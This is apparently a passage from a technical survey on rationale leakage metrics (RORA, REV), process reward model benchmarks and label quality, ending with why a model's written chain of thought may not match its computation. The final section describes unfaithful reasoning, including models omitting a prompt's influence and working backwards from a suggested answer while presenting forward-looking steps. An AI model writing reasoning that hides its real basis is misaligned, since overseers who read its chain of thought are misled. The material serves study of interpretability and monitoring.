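The method's weakness is that b contains the answer. The score cannot exceed −log g′[b](y), so the method works only if g′ cannot read the answer from b. If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.99, even a perfect rationale scores at most 0.01. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *RORA* and also found that a rationale that merely repeats the question scored 0.436, more than any human-written rationale in their main comparisons. REV never gives its models the question on its own, so repeating it counts as new information.

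### Making the evaluator ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues propose RORA, a three-stage method that scores only what is left of a rationale after the words that leak the answer stop being useful.

1. **Find the leaking words.** They train a small classifier on the rationales alone, measure how much each word contributes to its predictions, average this over the dataset, and flag the words above a threshold. The classifier should be small because a weak model is unlikely to follow reasoning and will rely on shortcuts.
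2. **Edit them.** A second model rewrites the flagged words once for each possible label and leaves the rest alone. In the pickup explanation, "implies" might become "does not imply" in the version written for "neutral". The correct label of the example remains "entailment" in every version, so the edited words no longer predict it.
3. **Train an evaluator on all versions.** Its loss is

L(Φ) = Σₑ [ Lₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Lₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1,

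where Φ is the evaluator, Lₑ is its ordinary prediction loss on the version written for label e, and w rescales its output. The second term is large when the evaluator could do better on one version by becoming more or less confident. A word such as "implies" is a good guide in one version and a bad one in another, so an evaluator that relies on it pays a penalty.

A baseline model Θ learns to predict the label from the input alone. The RORA score is the average over the original, unedited test rationales of

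log p_Φ(y | x, r) − log p_Θ(y | x).

Masking the flagged words, though easier, leaves clues about what they were. In "does [mask] imply", for example, the grammar suggests that the missing word is "not". Jiang and colleagues saw models exploit such patterns in pilot experiments.

The researchers tested the method on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts to answer. The human rationales were lists of relevant facts, which the researchers also rewrote to give away the answer. Scores are comparable only within a row.

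| Measure | Facts | Facts plus answer | Question restated with answer | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

RORA gave nearly the same score to the facts with and without the answer, and a much lower score to the answer alone. REV scored the answer alone highest. LAS scored the restated question above the facts, and was undefined where every rationale leaked. On rationales by four language models, RORA's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with human ratings, which is modest but higher than REV's 0.05.

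On ECQA, where the options change from question to question, both REV and RORA scored the human rationales well above the bare answers (0.284 against −0.010 for REV, and 1.30 against 0.025 for RORA). REV therefore fails worst when the same few labels recur throughout the dataset.

RORA requires the leak to be in particular words and the developer to choose the threshold and λ well. In the tests, a high threshold let restated questions keep some credit, while values of λ above 100 pushed all scores towards zero. RORA also does not check whether a rationale is true. Because it edits words, it would not remove a cue in the order of the sentences.

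ECQA has such a cue, since its rationales always begin with the correct option. Sun and colleagues trained a model on questions with their rationales in the original order. It scored 97.8% on test questions when the rationales were also in the original order, but 76.3% when their sentences were shuffled. A model trained on shuffled rationales scored 96.6% on shuffled ones. Shuffling removes this shortcut, but it suits only rationales whose sentences don't depend on one another, because it would destroy a derivation in which each step uses the one before.

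All three measures also depend on the evaluator's ability. The jacket problem fully determines its answer, so a model that could always solve it would gain nothing from any rationale, and chain A would score zero. A weaker model would gain from the same chain. For mathematics, the scores measure how much a rationale helps a particular evaluator, so a developer should report which evaluator was used.

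### Long solutions

A worked solution nearly always ends by stating its answer, so the tests above would class almost all solutions as leaking. One remedy is to delete every explicit statement of the answer, including the final answer line, before running the rationale-only test. This helps with rationales that only assert the answer, but not with derivations, because the last calculation still determines the result.

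It is more informative to find out when the answer appears. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, cut long chains of thought into ten segments of similar length, without splitting sentences, and located the first segment that states the correct answer. The method depended on the form of the answer:

- For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, a program looked for the number in the text.
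- For multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a judge model looked for the first complete and explicit statement of the answer. Its instructions forbade it to solve the problem or to piece an answer together from separate remarks.
- For ZebraLogic puzzles, where the solver fills a grid with facts such as who lives in which house, the judge also listed the correct cells that each segment stated for the first time. This measures partial leakage.

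The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions about complete answers on each of the last two sets and agreed with all of them. The number search is cruder because it would report an early leak whenever an intermediate result happened to equal the answer.

They then gave weaker models the first segment, the first two, and so on, and made them answer immediately. On AIME, among cases where the chain was right and the weaker model eventually succeeded, 94.5% of first successes came in or after the segment that stated the answer, so the models were mostly copying. When the models could continue reasoning before answering, 88.1% of first successes came before that segment, so the earlier text did help. On ZebraLogic, models that had to answer immediately first succeeded after seeing 82.8% of the correct cells on average, compared with 37.7% for those that could continue reasoning. A yes-or-no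 test for the complete answer would have missed that the ZebraLogic answer leaks gradually, cell by cell.

Cheng and colleagues count any explicit statement of the answer as leakage, even though the models wrote these chains blind, without having seen the answer. The position of the answer, like the answer-first rate, therefore means little unless it is compared with its position in blind chains.

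A rationale can also give away the answer before stating it. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, had a model write rationales with the answer in its prompt, and needed openings from them that did not give the answer away. They asked GPT-4o whether a reader could conclude the answer directly from the opening, without further reasoning. For 200 rationales from entailment tasks like SNLI, GPT-4o judged that the first fifth of the text gave away the answer in 4.5% of cases, the first two fifths in 24.5% and the first three fifths in 70%. They therefore used only the first fifth. However, GPT-4o saw the correct answer when judging, which may have made some hints look clearer than they were.

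The simplest check is to search for phrases such as "the given label", "the provided answer" or "the reference solution". A match is strong evidence that the writer saw the answer, unless the problem itself uses the phrase. A lack of matches is weak evidence, because many prompts tell the writer to hide the source. Text searches also miss leaks that use other wording. *NILE* (2020) removed e-SNLI explanations that copy the whole premise or hypothesis, which left about 532,000 training examples. This filter catches repetition, but it would keep the sentence about the pickup truck, in which "implies" gives away the label.

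### The two jacket chains

Chain B opens with "The answer is 74.80", subtracts that from 80 to get 5.20, and then subtracts 5.20 from 80. Only some of the tests distinguish chain B from chain A.

| Test | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader get the answer from the text alone? | Yes | Yes |
| And after deleting every "74.80"? | Yes, from 68 + 6.80 | Yes, from 80 − 5.20 |
| Where does the answer first appear? | In the last step | In the first sentence |
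| Does the arithmetic survive a different answer? | No | Yes |

Deleting the answer from chain B doesn't remove the leak, because the 5.20 was derived from the answer and still encodes it. LAS would class both chains as leaking and give them equal credit. REV would use "The total price is $74.80" as its baseline and measure little added information in either chain. RORA needs a fixed set of labels, and a number that occurs in only one problem would not stand out in an average over the dataset.

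The last row borrows RORA's idea of editing the leak. Replacing 74.80 with 70 in chain B and updating the difference gives "The answer is 70. 80 − 70 = 10 … 80 − 10 = 70." Every calculation is still true, so the chain would support any answer. The same edit to chain A would produce the false equation 68 + 6.80 = 70. This check takes little time on a short solution and distinguishes the two chains even if someone moves chain B's opening line to the end. But no test of the text can reveal that the writer of chain A knew the answer, and whether the writer knew it would make no difference to a student that learns from the text.

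### Keep, repair or discard

The tests lead to a decision if a developer applies them in this order:

1. **Run the three classifiers.** If adding the rationale to the input doesn't improve accuracy, discard the rationales as inputs for that classifier. If it does, and the rationale alone does little better than guessing, keep them.
2. **If the rationale alone does well, read a random sample of about 100.** For each one, decide whether it derives the answer or merely asserts it. Changing the answer, as in the jacket example, helps with this. If nearly all of them derive it, keep the dataset. If 20 out of 100 merely assert it, the share in the whole dataset is probably between 13% and 29%.
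3. **If many assert it, repair what can be repaired.** Delete statements of the answer and stock phrases, shuffle remarks whose order doesn't matter, and drop rationales that have nothing else in them. Then return to step 1.
4. **If the repaired rationales still mostly assert their answers, discard them.** Keep the problems and gold answers, and have a writer who cannot see the answers produce new rationales.

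For long solutions, where the classifiers provide little information, the developer can start at step 2 and compare where the answer appears with where it appears in blind solutions to the same problems. Solutions in which the answer appears much earlier than in the blind ones go to step 3.

ECQA may be worth repairing, because most of its rationales contain background knowledge and shuffling removes the worst shortcut. Most of CoS-E should be discarded. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues found background knowledge in only 141 (11.5%) of the 1,221 CoS-E rationales they sorted by hand. In e-SNLI, the cue is often the word that connects the two sentences, so deleting it may leave no explanation. Its explanations are unsuitable as inputs to a classifier, but a model can still learn to write them. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write the explanation first, then predicted the label from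 that text alone. They got 81.7% of the labels right, but only 64.3% of the explanations they graded by hand were correct.

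## Checking step labels

People, sampled completions and model judges all produce some wrong labels, and nobody can recheck hundreds of thousands of them. Developers therefore relabel a small random sample and count the mistakes, or train a PRM on the labels and test whether it finds errors that experts marked in other solutions. Most published work uses a PRM, because the same expert labels can be reused to test many label sets. This test is indirect, since a PRM can also fail because it is too small or was trained on the wrong kinds of problems.

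### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the usual test. Its 3,400 solutions come from 12 open models and cover problems from grade-school to olympiad level. A checker reads a problem and a solution with numbered steps, then gives the number of the first wrong step or reports that there is none. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a threshold. A step is wrong if it contains a calculation error, an invalid deduction or a misused concept, or if it lacks a necessary justification. Steps after the first error, such as "80 − 14 = 66" in chain C of the jacket example, don't count because it is unclear how to mark them.

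On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K found the first error in 53.1% of the erroneous solutions and passed 95.3% of the correct ones. The harmonic mean of these figures is

F1 = 2 × 53.1 × 95.3 / (53.1 + 95.3) = 68.2.

The ordinary average would be 74.2, but the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure. A checker that passes every solution scores 0 with the harmonic mean, while its ordinary average would be 50. The overall ProcessBench score is the average F1 over four sets of problems.

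*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes between accepting a flawed solution, naming the wrong step as the error, and rejecting a correct solution. The first two mistakes both lower accuracy on erroneous solutions, so the 53.1% doesn't show how often the PRM missed the error altogether. Whether the PRM missed the error or put it in the wrong step matters little when the PRM only selects solutions, because a low score on any step counts against the whole solution, but it matters more when developers use the scores to reward individual steps.

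A checker cannot do well on ProcessBench by learning where errors usually occur. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that guessing the wrong step from its position did no better than chance. On erroneous GSM8K solutions, the best positional guess was right about 19% of the time, while a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 52% of the time.

The expert labels are also imperfect. The researchers kept a solution only if three out of five annotators agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30% of the solutions. The test therefore leaves out the most disputed solutions, and a PRM would probably do worse on an unfiltered set. Even among the flawed solutions kept from Omni-MATH, the hardest set, the first three annotators agreed only 47.8% of the time. The researchers also gave annotators the reference solutions because they had hesitated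 over hard problems without them, and knowing the answer may have influenced these labels too.

### Finer tests and recent scores

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) test particular kinds of error, including false statements, contradictions between steps, circular logic and missing prerequisites. They made most of their 6,216 cases, which have 83,456 step labels in total, by having GPT-4o add errors to correct PRM800K solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and found over 92% of the changes correct, so up to 8% of the cases may have faulty labels. People scored 83.8 on the test.

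*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the natural mistakes of stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short answer that a checker could compare. Experts spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in these solutions. A step also counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake or uses a result without justifying it. Under this rule, all four lines of chain C are wrong.

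| Checker | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Hard2Verify (first error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (2024) | 87.9 | 68.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (2025) | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | – | 69.7 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 75.8 | 74.6 | – |

GPRM is one of the strongest PRMs of 2026, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored higher on ProcessBench in January 2025. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves that model out of its ProcessBench comparison, which shows GPRM 5.4 points ahead of a strong baseline but only 1.5 points ahead of another PRM, GenPRM-7B. GPRM has a clearer lead on PRMBench.

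GPRM judges each step after reading the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on earlier steps. In the researchers' analysis, showing the checker the later steps reduced the share of cases in which it named the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute this largely to detours that look like mistakes until later steps use them. However, a search that scores unfinished solutions has to complete each candidate before GPRM can judge it.

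General language models remain strong competitors. GPT-5 scores 85.8 on Hard2Verify when it has to judge every step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports 83.9 for the newer GPT-5.4, but with a different prompt, so the two scores do not show a decline. A model that can write a sound proof may still be poor at checking one. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors in proofs it had to check.

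PRMs trained on mathematics do much worse on other kinds of problems. On the three sets of logical and scientific problems that *LSR-Ben* (2026) labels "mix", "deductive" and "inductive", Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 27.7, 22.2 and 33.9. The general model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 52.3, 44.9 and 67.5.

### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

Before ProcessBench, developers judged PRMs mainly by their accuracy in best-of-N selection. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team showed that this can rank PRMs incorrectly. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on several sets of labels, then tested each one with best-of-N selection and on ProcessBench.

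The Qwen team used four sets of step labels. For the first, they made hard Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions, using eight completions per step. For the second, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judge the steps of the same solutions. The third set was the human labels from PRM800K, after the team removed problems that also appeared in the test. The fourth was the original Monte Carlo labels from Math-Shepherd.

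| Labels | Solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, MATH | F1, OlympiadBench | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Monte Carlo, new | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

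The best-of-8 figures are average accuracies over seven tests, using eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Of the first three sets of labels, human labels produced the model that was best at finding errors, and the new Monte Carlo labels produced the worst. The order was reversed for best-of-8 selection.

The judge and the new Monte Carlo labels can be compared most cleanly because they cover the same solutions. The judge's lead of 6.4 points in average F1 comes entirely from harder problems, since the Monte Carlo labels did better on GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 12.7% of the flawed solutions and passed 41.3% of the correct ones, compared with 24.7% and 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. This fits the weakness of Monte Carlo labels on hard problems, where all eight completions may fail even after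 a correct step.

The human labels cover different solutions, all to MATH problems, so their lead may come partly from the choice of solutions. Still, with less than a third as much data, they gave the best results on the olympiad sets.

The reversal in the best-of-8 ranking is less certain, because the three averages differ by only one point and the Math-Shepherd labels came last on both measures. A majority vote over the same eight solutions reached 66.2%, which was better than all four PRMs. It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 selection barely distinguished PRMs whose ability to find errors differed by 16 points.

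### Right answers reached by wrong steps

Best-of-8 selection can penalise accurate step scores. Suppose chain C is the only one of eight solutions to the jacket problem that ends in $74.80. A PRM that gives the wrong discount step a low score will probably choose another solution and fail the test, while one that scores the step highly may choose chain C and pass.

Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. Among the ProcessBench solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 solutions with such errors. Averaged over the four sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the first error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%.

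The researchers also recorded where each PRM gave its lowest score. For four public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, this was the final step in over 40% of responses. In an eight-step solution, chance alone would put it there 12.5% of the time. The final step usually states the answer, and the lowest score largely determines the product or minimum of a solution's step scores, so these PRMs behaved much like outcome reward models. Math-Shepherd's labels may explain why its PRM did so. Once a solution has stated its answer, there is nothing left to complete, so the last step's label only records whether the answer is right.

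Best-of-8 selection is a poor measure of step checking. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored 68.9% on it, close to the 69.3% of the team's best PRM. On ProcessBench, which tests step checking directly, the outcome reward model scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3. Later PRM work, including GPRM, commonly reports both kinds of test.

### Accepting a wrong step

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that a system may build on a wrong step it has accepted, but often just has to try again if it rejects a right one.

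Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a version of this for best-of-N selection. Suppose a checker gives each solution a simple yes or no, and the developer picks at random among those with a yes. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct and α the share of incorrect ones that the checker accepts. If it never rejects a correct solution, then as N grows, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

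p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.3, this is 0.5/0.65, or 77%, and sampling more solutions cannot raise it. If the checker instead rejects 30% of correct solutions but accepts no incorrect ones, the chance approaches 100% as more solutions are sampled.

Existing PRMs tend to accept wrong steps, which is the more harmful mistake. On PRMBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but caught only 30.7% of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the training data. They report that 73.1% of steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because one wrong step makes a solution wrong. A PRM that learns each label separately can therefore do well by accepting most steps.

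PRISM trains on pairs of possible next steps and teaches the PRM to score the valid one higher. It creates more invalid steps by placing a later step from the same solution too early. In a quadratic equation, for example, this could be the final root placed before the simplifications that lead to it. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%.

### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

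Zhang and colleagues improved their labels by combining two methods. Their consensus filter works as follows:

1. Sampled completions provide a label for each step.
2. A judge model reads the same solution and names the first wrong step, if any.
3. The developer keeps the solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step or both find none.

The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the kept solutions did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 scores barely changed. The filter therefore reduced the amount of training data needed but not the labelling work, since the Monte Carlo method and the judge both still had to label every solution.

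The team then filtered three million solutions down to 1.5 million and trained their final PRMs. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. Hard labels did much better than soft ones on the filtered data, although there had been little difference before filtering. The researchers argue that giving a correct step a soft label below 1 makes correct and wrong steps harder to distinguish. On the unfiltered data, requiring more than one successful completion for a positive label made the PRM worse.

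*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) introduced a method that did better than Qwen's PRM on MATH problems, but Qwen's PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench score. However, Qwen's consensus filter, like the similar one in *GenPRM*, keeps a wrong label whenever the judge and the completions make the same mistake.

### Adjusting for the model that completes the solution

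In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) clean Monte Carlo labels without a judge. They compared Monte Carlo labels with the expert labels in ProcessBench and found that, on problems the completer seldom solves, the Monte Carlo labels tend to place the first error too early, because completions fail even after correct steps. Labels from a strong completer also place some errors too late, particularly on problems it usually solves, because it repairs the first mistake and fails only after more have accumulated.

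Their correction uses the completer's success rate on the problem alone, which they call its self-confidence, SC. If a share cₜ of the completions from step t succeeds, the corrected label is

ŷₜ = min(cₜ / SC, 1).

If a strong completer solves a problem 80% of the time but succeeds in two of eight completions after a doubtful step, the step's label is 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31. A weaker completer that solves the problem 40% of the time and succeeds in one of eight completions after the step gives the same label, 0.125/0.4. Only the two steps before the first complete failure get these soft labels, because the real error is often there. Earlier steps count as correct.

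Ding and colleagues also leave out problems on which the completer is unreliable, and run completions only on solutions with wrong answers. They label solutions with right answers as correct without further checks, so some solutions like chain C will be mislabeled. The method raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels. A completer with only 1.5 billion parameters was enough to produce useful labels.

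However, the corrected labels still measure the chance of reaching the answer, and the gain did not carry over to other subjects. On the same three sets of logical and scientific problems, a PRM from this project scored between 8.6 and 13.1. Xie and colleagues, whose method discounts completions that repair a mistake, object that SCAN still depends on the abilities of a fixed completer.

### Putting a known error into a correct solution

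If a developer creates the error, its position is known from the start. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, do this for logic problems:

1. A program builds a chain of symbolic steps, and a prover checks that each one follows from the facts and earlier steps.
2. The program puts an error into one step, choosing a kind of error that suits the rule used there.
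3. For most kinds of error, the prover confirms that the changed conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. If it does follow, the program discards the example.
4. The program recalculates all later steps from the wrong conclusion.
5. A translation step turns the correct and the flawed chain into ordinary language, using the same names and background in both.

Applied to chain A, this procedure could change the discount from 12 to 14, and the following lines would become 66, 6.60 and 72.60. The label for the first wrong step would be certain, and the later lines would contain no further errors that might reveal it. But the procedure adds only one error and carries it through to the end, so it would never produce chain C, whose second error cancels the first.

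The examples are also a hard test. On 100 chains of seven to ten steps, Gemini 3.1 did best, classifying 94.1% of steps correctly but finding the first error in only 82.5% of chains. GPT-5 scored 86.6% on steps and 57.5% on first errors. Balcan and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical setting, learning to find the first error and learning to check the latest step are equivalent problems, since a checker can examine each step in turn and stop at the first rejection. But one false alarm makes the checker stop at the wrong step, which helps explain why the models scored lower on finding the first error.

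Training on these examples improved best-of-8 selection on logic tests, from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. On ProcessBench, 20,000 examples raised the Llama model's F1 only from 4.1 to 19.2. Labels on artificial logic problems, though certain to be correct, were therefore a poor substitute for less certain labels on real mathematics.

### Correcting a judge that is too strict

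Developers can also measure a judge's errors and describe those errors to the judge. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts on PRM800K steps with the human labels. The judge's approval rate on their test set was 7.8 percentage points too low. The shortfall was 14.6 points for computations and 11.9 for verifications. It also grew over the course of a solution, with an approval rate 2.7 points too high in the first fifth and 32.2 points too low in the last.

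The researchers added a plain-text summary of these tendencies to the judge's prompt and had it grade new steps. The overall gap fell to 0.9 points, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. But 91.6% of the steps were sound, so a judge that approved every step would have been more accurate. On a sample with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The summary made the judge more lenient but hardly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones.

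The detail about step types and positions did not measurably improve the correction, since giving the judge only the overall gap worked equally well. A developer can still use that detail to choose which labels to inspect. The human labels are the standard, so the judge also learns any bias they contain. Murugaboopathy and colleagues counted PRM800K's neutral steps as unsound, although Lightman and colleagues had found that treating them as positive gave the best selection.

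This kind of correction can also do harm. On a balanced set of web tasks, where the judge approved nearly the right share of actions, it widened the gap from 0.4 to 38.6 points. The researchers therefore apply it only when the gap is clearly larger than chance would explain, and undo it if the gap does not shrink on newly labelled steps.

### Translating steps into a formal language

Formal proof software can replace the judge's opinion with a proof. In a language such as Lean, a small program accepts a statement only if it comes with a proof that follows fixed rules. Before the program can check ordinary written reasoning, a model has to translate each step into the formal language. The program checks only the translation, which may differ in meaning from the original step.

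The jacket problem shows how this can fail in both directions:

| Written step | Translation | Result of the formal check | Is the written step valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 80 is 14 | 0.15 × 80 = 14 | Fails | No |
| 15% of 80 is 14 | 0.15 × 80 = 12 | Passes | No |
| 10% of 88 is 8.80 | 0.10 × 88 = 8.80 | Passes | No |
| 10% of 68 is 6.80 | 0.10 × 68 = 6.08 | Fails | Yes |

In the second row, the translator corrected the mistake that the check was supposed to find. A capable model may do this without being asked, just as a strong completer repairs a wrong step. In the third row, the translation is accurate but incomplete. The arithmetic is correct, but the step wrongly uses 88 as the price to be taxed. A useful translation would define the tax as 10% of the reduced price, and the reduced price as $80 minus 15%. In the last row, a copying mistake in the translation makes a valid step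 fail.

A proof can also fail because the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the software did not find a proof that exists. A developer who labels the step wrong after every failed proof will therefore reject some valid reasoning, probably more often on hard problems.

Some precautions reduce these risks. The translator can define quantities such as "reduced price" from the problem statement before seeing the solution. A second model can turn the formal statement back into words without seeing the original, so that a person or program can compare the two versions. A sample of translations still needs checking by hand, because the proof software cannot detect that it has proved the wrong statement. Chi and Wang avoid this problem by starting with symbols and translating them into words, but then an error in the wording can make a correct label wrong. Balcan and colleagues add that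 formal methods do not extend directly to many areas where people use language models.

### An audit of 400 labels

A benchmark score does not give the error rate of a particular set of labels. To estimate it, a developer can draw 400 labels at random and have experts judge the same steps without seeing the existing labels. Suppose 24 of the 400 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a 95% margin of

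1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 3.7% and 8.3%.

A low error rate per step can affect many solutions. If each solution has ten steps and errors occur independently, the share of solutions with at least one wrong label is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Across the margin, this share would range from 31% to 58%. In practice, wrong labels often come in groups, because a judge that misunderstands a problem may mislabel several steps of the solution. A ten-step solution has 0.6 wrong labels on average, so if every affected solution had three wrong labels, only 20% of solutions would be affected.

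The margin of error will also be too small if errors are grouped and the sample contains many steps from the same problem. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues accounted for this grouping in their statistical models of step quality, the standard errors roughly tripled. The simplest remedy is to draw each of the 400 steps from a different problem.

The overall error rate can hide a large difference between positive and negative labels. Suppose 320 of the sampled labels are positive, with 8 wrong, and 80 are negative, with 16 wrong. The error rate is 6% overall, but 2.5% for positive labels and 20% for negative ones. A PRM trained on these labels would learn from many sound steps marked as errors. The margin of error for the negative labels is nearly 9 percentage points, so a developer who needs a more precise figure should sample more of them.

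The auditors make mistakes too. If they misjudge 2% of steps at random, a true label error rate of e produces a disagreement rate of 0.98e + 0.02(1 − e), so a 6% disagreement rate implies that e is about 4.2%. Having two people judge each step independently and then discuss their disagreements reduces auditing mistakes, but the discarded ProcessBench solutions suggest that some disputes will remain on olympiad problems.

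### What step checking finds in the jacket chains

Chain C is the easiest case, because any checker that does the arithmetic can reject its first line.

Chain B contains no false statement, so a checker will reject the chain only if it tests whether each step is justified. ProcessBench's criteria count missing justifications as errors, and Hard2Verify's do so more strictly.

Existing PRMs are weaker at finding such faults than at finding false statements. On PRMBench, GPRM-14B scored 80.3 on false statements but 64.8 on circular logic and 65.9 on missing prerequisites, the two categories closest to chain B. PRISM's training pairs may help because they teach a PRM to reject a result that comes too early, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test PRISM on leaked answers.

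A formal prover could also accept chain B. The price of $74.80 follows from the problem, so software that searches for its own proof will find one and accept the opening line. Chi and Wang address a related difficulty by checking separately for misordered steps and circular dependencies, because a chain can have these faults even when every statement in it is true. To reject chain B, a formal check would have to accept a step only if the lines written before it supply the proof.

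Chains A and D have the same words, so no improvement in the labels would separate them.

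## Why written reasoning may differ from the model's computation

A language model generates its chain of thought the same way it generates any other text. For each token, the network passes the text so far through its layers, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and samples one. The computation happens in the activations, the numbers its layers produce, but readers see only the tokens.

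Even the best written account of a model's computation would leave out almost all of it, because each token can hold so little information. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17 bits. A layer that represents each position with 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits at that position, and large models have dozens of layers.

Ordinary training doesn't require the text to describe the activations either. In pretraining, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In reinforcement learning on final answers, the reward depends only on the answer. Two networks that give the same probabilities to the same tokens therefore get the same loss and expected reward, even if one works through the jacket problem line by line and the other computes the total before writing the first line. Pretraining makes the text resemble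 human reasoning, so it is readable, but it may not accurately describe the network's computation.

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its computation, even though the two may differ. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Of the medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did.

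### How much a network can do between tokens

A language model can work out only a limited amount without writing. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and computation at later positions in the text can use results from earlier ones. But a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough sequence of operations, each depending on the previous result, therefore has to pass through the text.

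Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of dependent operations between two points that a reader can interpret, such as two tokens. An addition or a multiplication counts as one operation. Adding n numbers counts as log₂ n, because the network can add many pairs at once. For a standard transformer with L layers, activation vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens, the depth grows in proportion to at most

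L (log T + log D).

For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, or 11,662 at the maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 20. The smallest model in the family, with 1 billion parameters, has a bound of 4,490.

These are upper limits, and a trained network may use much less. But the jacket problem takes only four dependent calculations on paper, so even if each takes many operations inside the network, depth alone is unlikely to stop a model from computing the total before it writes anything.

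### Forms of unfaithful reasoning

A model's written reasoning can differ from its computation in several ways. The table illustrates them with versions of the jacket problem, and its last column describes what a reader cannot see.

| Form | Written text | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer settled early (chain D) | 15% of 80 is 12. 80 − 12 = 68. 10% of 68 is 6.80. 68 + 6.80 = 74.80. | The network had reached 74.80 before the first line. |
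| Influence left out | The same four lines | The prompt mentioned that a shop assistant got 74.80. Without that remark, the model would have given another total. |
| Error silently corrected | 15% of 80 is 14. 80 − 12 = 68. 10% of 68 is 6.80. 68 + 6.80 = 74.80. | The network subtracted 12 and ignored the written 14. |
| Working backwards | 15% of 80 is 12. 80 − 12 = 68. The tax is 8. 68 + 8 = 76. | The prompt suggested 76, and the network chose 8 to make the total match. |

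These forms can overlap. A model that works backwards from a suggestion often leaves the suggestion out of its text as well.

Random sampling may explain some silent corrections. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 0.7 and "14" a probability of 0.1, but the sampler picks "14". When the model generates the next line, it can still use the problem and the earlier activations that favoured 12. If it continues from 12, the text contains an error that did not affect the answer. In chain C, however, the error did affect the answer.

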